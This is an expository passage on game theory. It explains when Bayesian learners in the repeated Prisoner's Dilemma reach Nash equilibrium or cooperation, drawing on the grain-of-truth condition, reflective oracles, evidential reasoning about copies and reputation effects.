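In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually come as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium. Their players see all moves, know their own rewards, and maximize discounted reward under their beliefs. The main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". In the simplest case, this means each player gives the other's actual strategy a prior weight above zero.

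The proof has three steps. First, a Bayesian mixture that contains the truth eventually predicts the whole future course of play almost correctly. Second, the players always choose best replies to their beliefs, so once those beliefs are almost correct, the players are in an approximate subjective equilibrium. Third, the course of play is then close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, given the others' actual strategies.

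The third step allows players to miss a profitable cooperative strategy forever, because the theorem concerns only the moves that they actually make. In the example with two three-step players, either could gain a lot by changing strategy. But two players who always defect, whatever happens, would make exactly the same moves, and neither of them could gain by changing. In general, we can construct the matching Nash equilibrium by replacing each player's unobserved reactions with the ones the other player expects.

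The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Mutual defection is always one. Mutual cooperation is another if each player punishes any defection by defecting forever and the discount factor is at least 1/3. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) points out that short-sighted rational learners converge to an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Patient learners may reach either equilibrium.

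Kalai and Lehrer's example shows how much depends on the prior. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe it as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which every possible strategy cooperates up to some round t, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. One of these strategies has no final round t, so it never defects first. The best reply to any belief about which of these strategies the other player follows is also one of them, so the players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth.

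With the 2005 rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, a player keeps cooperating as long as it puts the chance that the other will start defecting in any given round at 39 per cent or less. Two such players cooperate forever. But if one player is almost certain that the other will start defecting in round 10, it defects in round 9, and both defect from then on. The first player never finds out whether the other intended to cooperate forever.

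If the players don't know their rewards or can't see all the moves, even the link to Nash equilibrium no longer holds. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies is then a subjective equilibrium under suitable beliefs. For instance, a player may believe, as under a dogmatic prior, that departing from its habit in any way would be disastrous.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to achieve

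The 2005 agents don't meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. AIξ assumes that its opponent's moves depend only on the previous round, but another AIξ agent bases its moves on counts from the whole game. Because its prior is uniform, AIξ also gives zero probability to an opponent defecting forever, no matter how accurately it learns to predict the next round.

Meulemans and colleagues explain that a larger class of opponents doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose agent 1's best strategy is missing from agent 2's class. If we add it, agent 2's predictions change. Its best strategy may change too, and the new one may be missing from agent 1's class. Adding that strategy may then change agent 1's best strategy. To meet the condition, a class must already contain the best replies to beliefs about the class itself.

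Several results suggested that no rich class of this kind could exist. Nachbar showed that four plausible requirements conflict in certain games. Roughly, players should learn to predict each other, the class should stay the same under simple changes such as renaming the moves, it should contain a nearly best reply, and every randomized strategy should have a deterministic counterpart. Of the five games from 2005, this result covers only Battle of the Sexes and Matching Pennies. It excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting is always better in the current round.

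Foster and Young raised another difficulty, which Matching Pennies illustrates. A rational player randomizes only if both moves have the same expected value. If we change the rewards by tiny random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomize. But if they can predict each other's moves, the player who would lose a round should switch.

Wyeth and colleagues found a class that meets the condition in every computable repeated game. It consists of all the strategies that programs can produce with the help of a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about such programs, for example whether a program will cooperate with a probability above 1/2. If a program queries the oracle with this question about itself and then does the opposite of what the answer implies, any fixed answer would be wrong. In that case, the oracle answers yes or no at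 random with equal chances, so the program cooperates with a probability of exactly 1/2, for which both answers are permitted.

The class contains every computable strategy, including three-step tit-for-tat, and the best replies to a mixture of all its members. It avoids Nachbar's result because some of its randomizing strategies have no deterministic counterpart. It avoids Foster and Young's because it allows only countably many games and strategies, and the oracle can produce the exact ties that randomizing requires. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so Bayesian players who use this class eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

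This removes an obstacle to mutual prediction, but it doesn't show that the players will cooperate. Two players who have settled into mutual defection satisfy the theorem, even if each would have responded to three cooperative moves. The theorem also gives no time limit. All players must use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues themselves find hard to justify. A program can approximate some of these oracles as closely as desired, but it can never determine how close it has come.

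Their result for Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn model at a time, is stronger in that it applies even if the players don't know the game or that other players exist. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best reply to the others' real strategies approaches 1. If the discount factor is 0.9, this rules out the two waiting three-step players, because defecting isn't a good reply to a player who would respond to cooperation. Two players who always defect are still possible.

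### Treating one's own move as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that reach cooperation in another way, by using a single mixture to predict both their own moves and their opponents'. If an agent assigns high probability to its opponent reasoning the same way, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too.

In their example, two such agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of zero, so they care only about the current round. Mutual cooperation earns each of them 2 points and mutual defection earns 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent's prior has two parts:

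- With probability α, the opponent is an exact copy. Both follow the same deterministic strategy, drawn from a large class.
- With probability 1 − α, the two strategies are independent draws from that class.

Let m be the prior probability that a strategy drawn from the class makes the moves seen so far, and suppose that both players have made the same moves. If they are copies, a single draw explains all the moves, with probability m. If they are independent, it takes two draws, with probability m². The probability that the opponent is a copy is therefore

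$$s=\frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m+(1-\alpha)m^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}$$

Let p be the probability that an independently drawn strategy cooperates next. If the agent cooperates, it expects the opponent to cooperate with probability s + (1 − s)p. If it defects, this probability is only (1 − s)p, because a copy would defect too. Cooperating earns 2 points times the first probability, while defecting earns 1 point plus 2 times the second. The difference is

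$$2\,[s+(1-s)p]-\bigl[1+2(1-s)p\bigr]=2s-1$$

The agent therefore cooperates if s is above 1/2, that is, if α > m/(1 + m). The value of p doesn't matter. With the 2005 rewards, the difference is 3s − 1, so the condition becomes α > m/(2 + m).

Suppose that 20 per cent of the strategies in the class, by weight, never cooperate with an opponent who keeps defecting. The others first cooperate in round 1 with probability 1/2, in round 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The probability m after k rounds of mutual defection is then 0.2 + 0.8/2^k.

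| Rounds of mutual defection | m | m/(1 + m) | s if α = 0.25 | s if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.2 | 0.17 | – | 0.47 |

With α = 0.25, both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate in the fourth. When each sees the other switch in the same round, the probability it assigns to facing a copy rises from 53 to 87 per cent. From then on, m can only fall or stay the same, so they keep cooperating. With α = 0.15, the probability never reaches 1/2, and they defect forever. With the 2005 rewards, a probability of 1/3 is enough, so the agents with α = 0.15 would start cooperating in round 4.

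The identical moves that kept the 2005 agents from learning bring about cooperation here. AIξ treats the opponent's simultaneous move as independent of its own, so it cannot use the identical moves as evidence.

With a discount factor of zero, the agents have no reason to experiment, so their cooperation doesn't result from exploration, and a search depth of 1 is enough to produce it. The method also fails against the three-step player. With α = 0.25, the agent would defect three times and cooperate in round 4, but the three-step player would still defect. The agent would then know that its opponent is not a copy and defect in every later round, so it would never learn how the opponent responds to a longer run of cooperation.

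Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. On the causal view, the agent should defect, because its move can't affect a simultaneous one and defecting earns 1 point more whatever the opponent does. Defenders of the evidential view reply that an exact copy will always make the same move, so the agent is choosing between 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 point for mutual defection.

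Meulemans and colleagues also show that an ordinary Bayesian agent would behave the same way if its class included an environment that copies its current move. If that environment has a prior weight of α, the condition for cooperating is the same. The agent would falsely believe that its cooperation causes the opponent's, but as long as the opponent is identical to it, nothing it sees would contradict the belief.

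They justify a large α by simplicity, since a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. However, two agents can differ in many more ways than they can be identical, so the total weights of the two possibilities may be much closer than this comparison suggests. If both parts of the prior have weight 1/2, the agents in the example defect once and then cooperate.

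### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Rational players who are not copies can also cooperate if each considers what the other believes. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed this in 1982 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. But if both players are certain that the other is rational, they defect in the last round. Neither can then gain anything by cooperating in the second-to-last round, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

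The argument fails if there is a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds with the 2005 rewards, and player 2 thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that player 1 plays tit-for-tat. If player 2 expected a rational player 1 to defect in every round, a single cooperative move in round 1 would convince player 2 that it faces tit-for-tat. Player 2 would then cooperate from round 2 until just before the end. A rational player 1 who imitated tit-for-tat and defected in the last round would earn 0 + 4 + 7 × 3 + 1 = 26 points, compared with 10 for constant defection, so constant defection can't be an equilibrium.

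The actual equilibrium is more complicated, because player 2 also knows that player 1 has a reason to pretend. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in most rounds, even if the chance of tit-for-tat is small. They cooperate to protect a reputation. AIξ can't plan for this because it doesn't model what its opponent believes.

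The result would be weaker if the 1 per cent chance were that player 1 plays three-step tit-for-tat. That strategy never cooperates first, so a rational player 1 can't imitate it by making the first cooperative move. Player 2 would have to cooperate three times to start cooperation. If player 2 expects a rational player 1 to keep defecting, this is worthwhile only with at least 157 rounds left, by the depth formula for two possible opponents. In any shorter game, mutual defection throughout remains an equilibrium.
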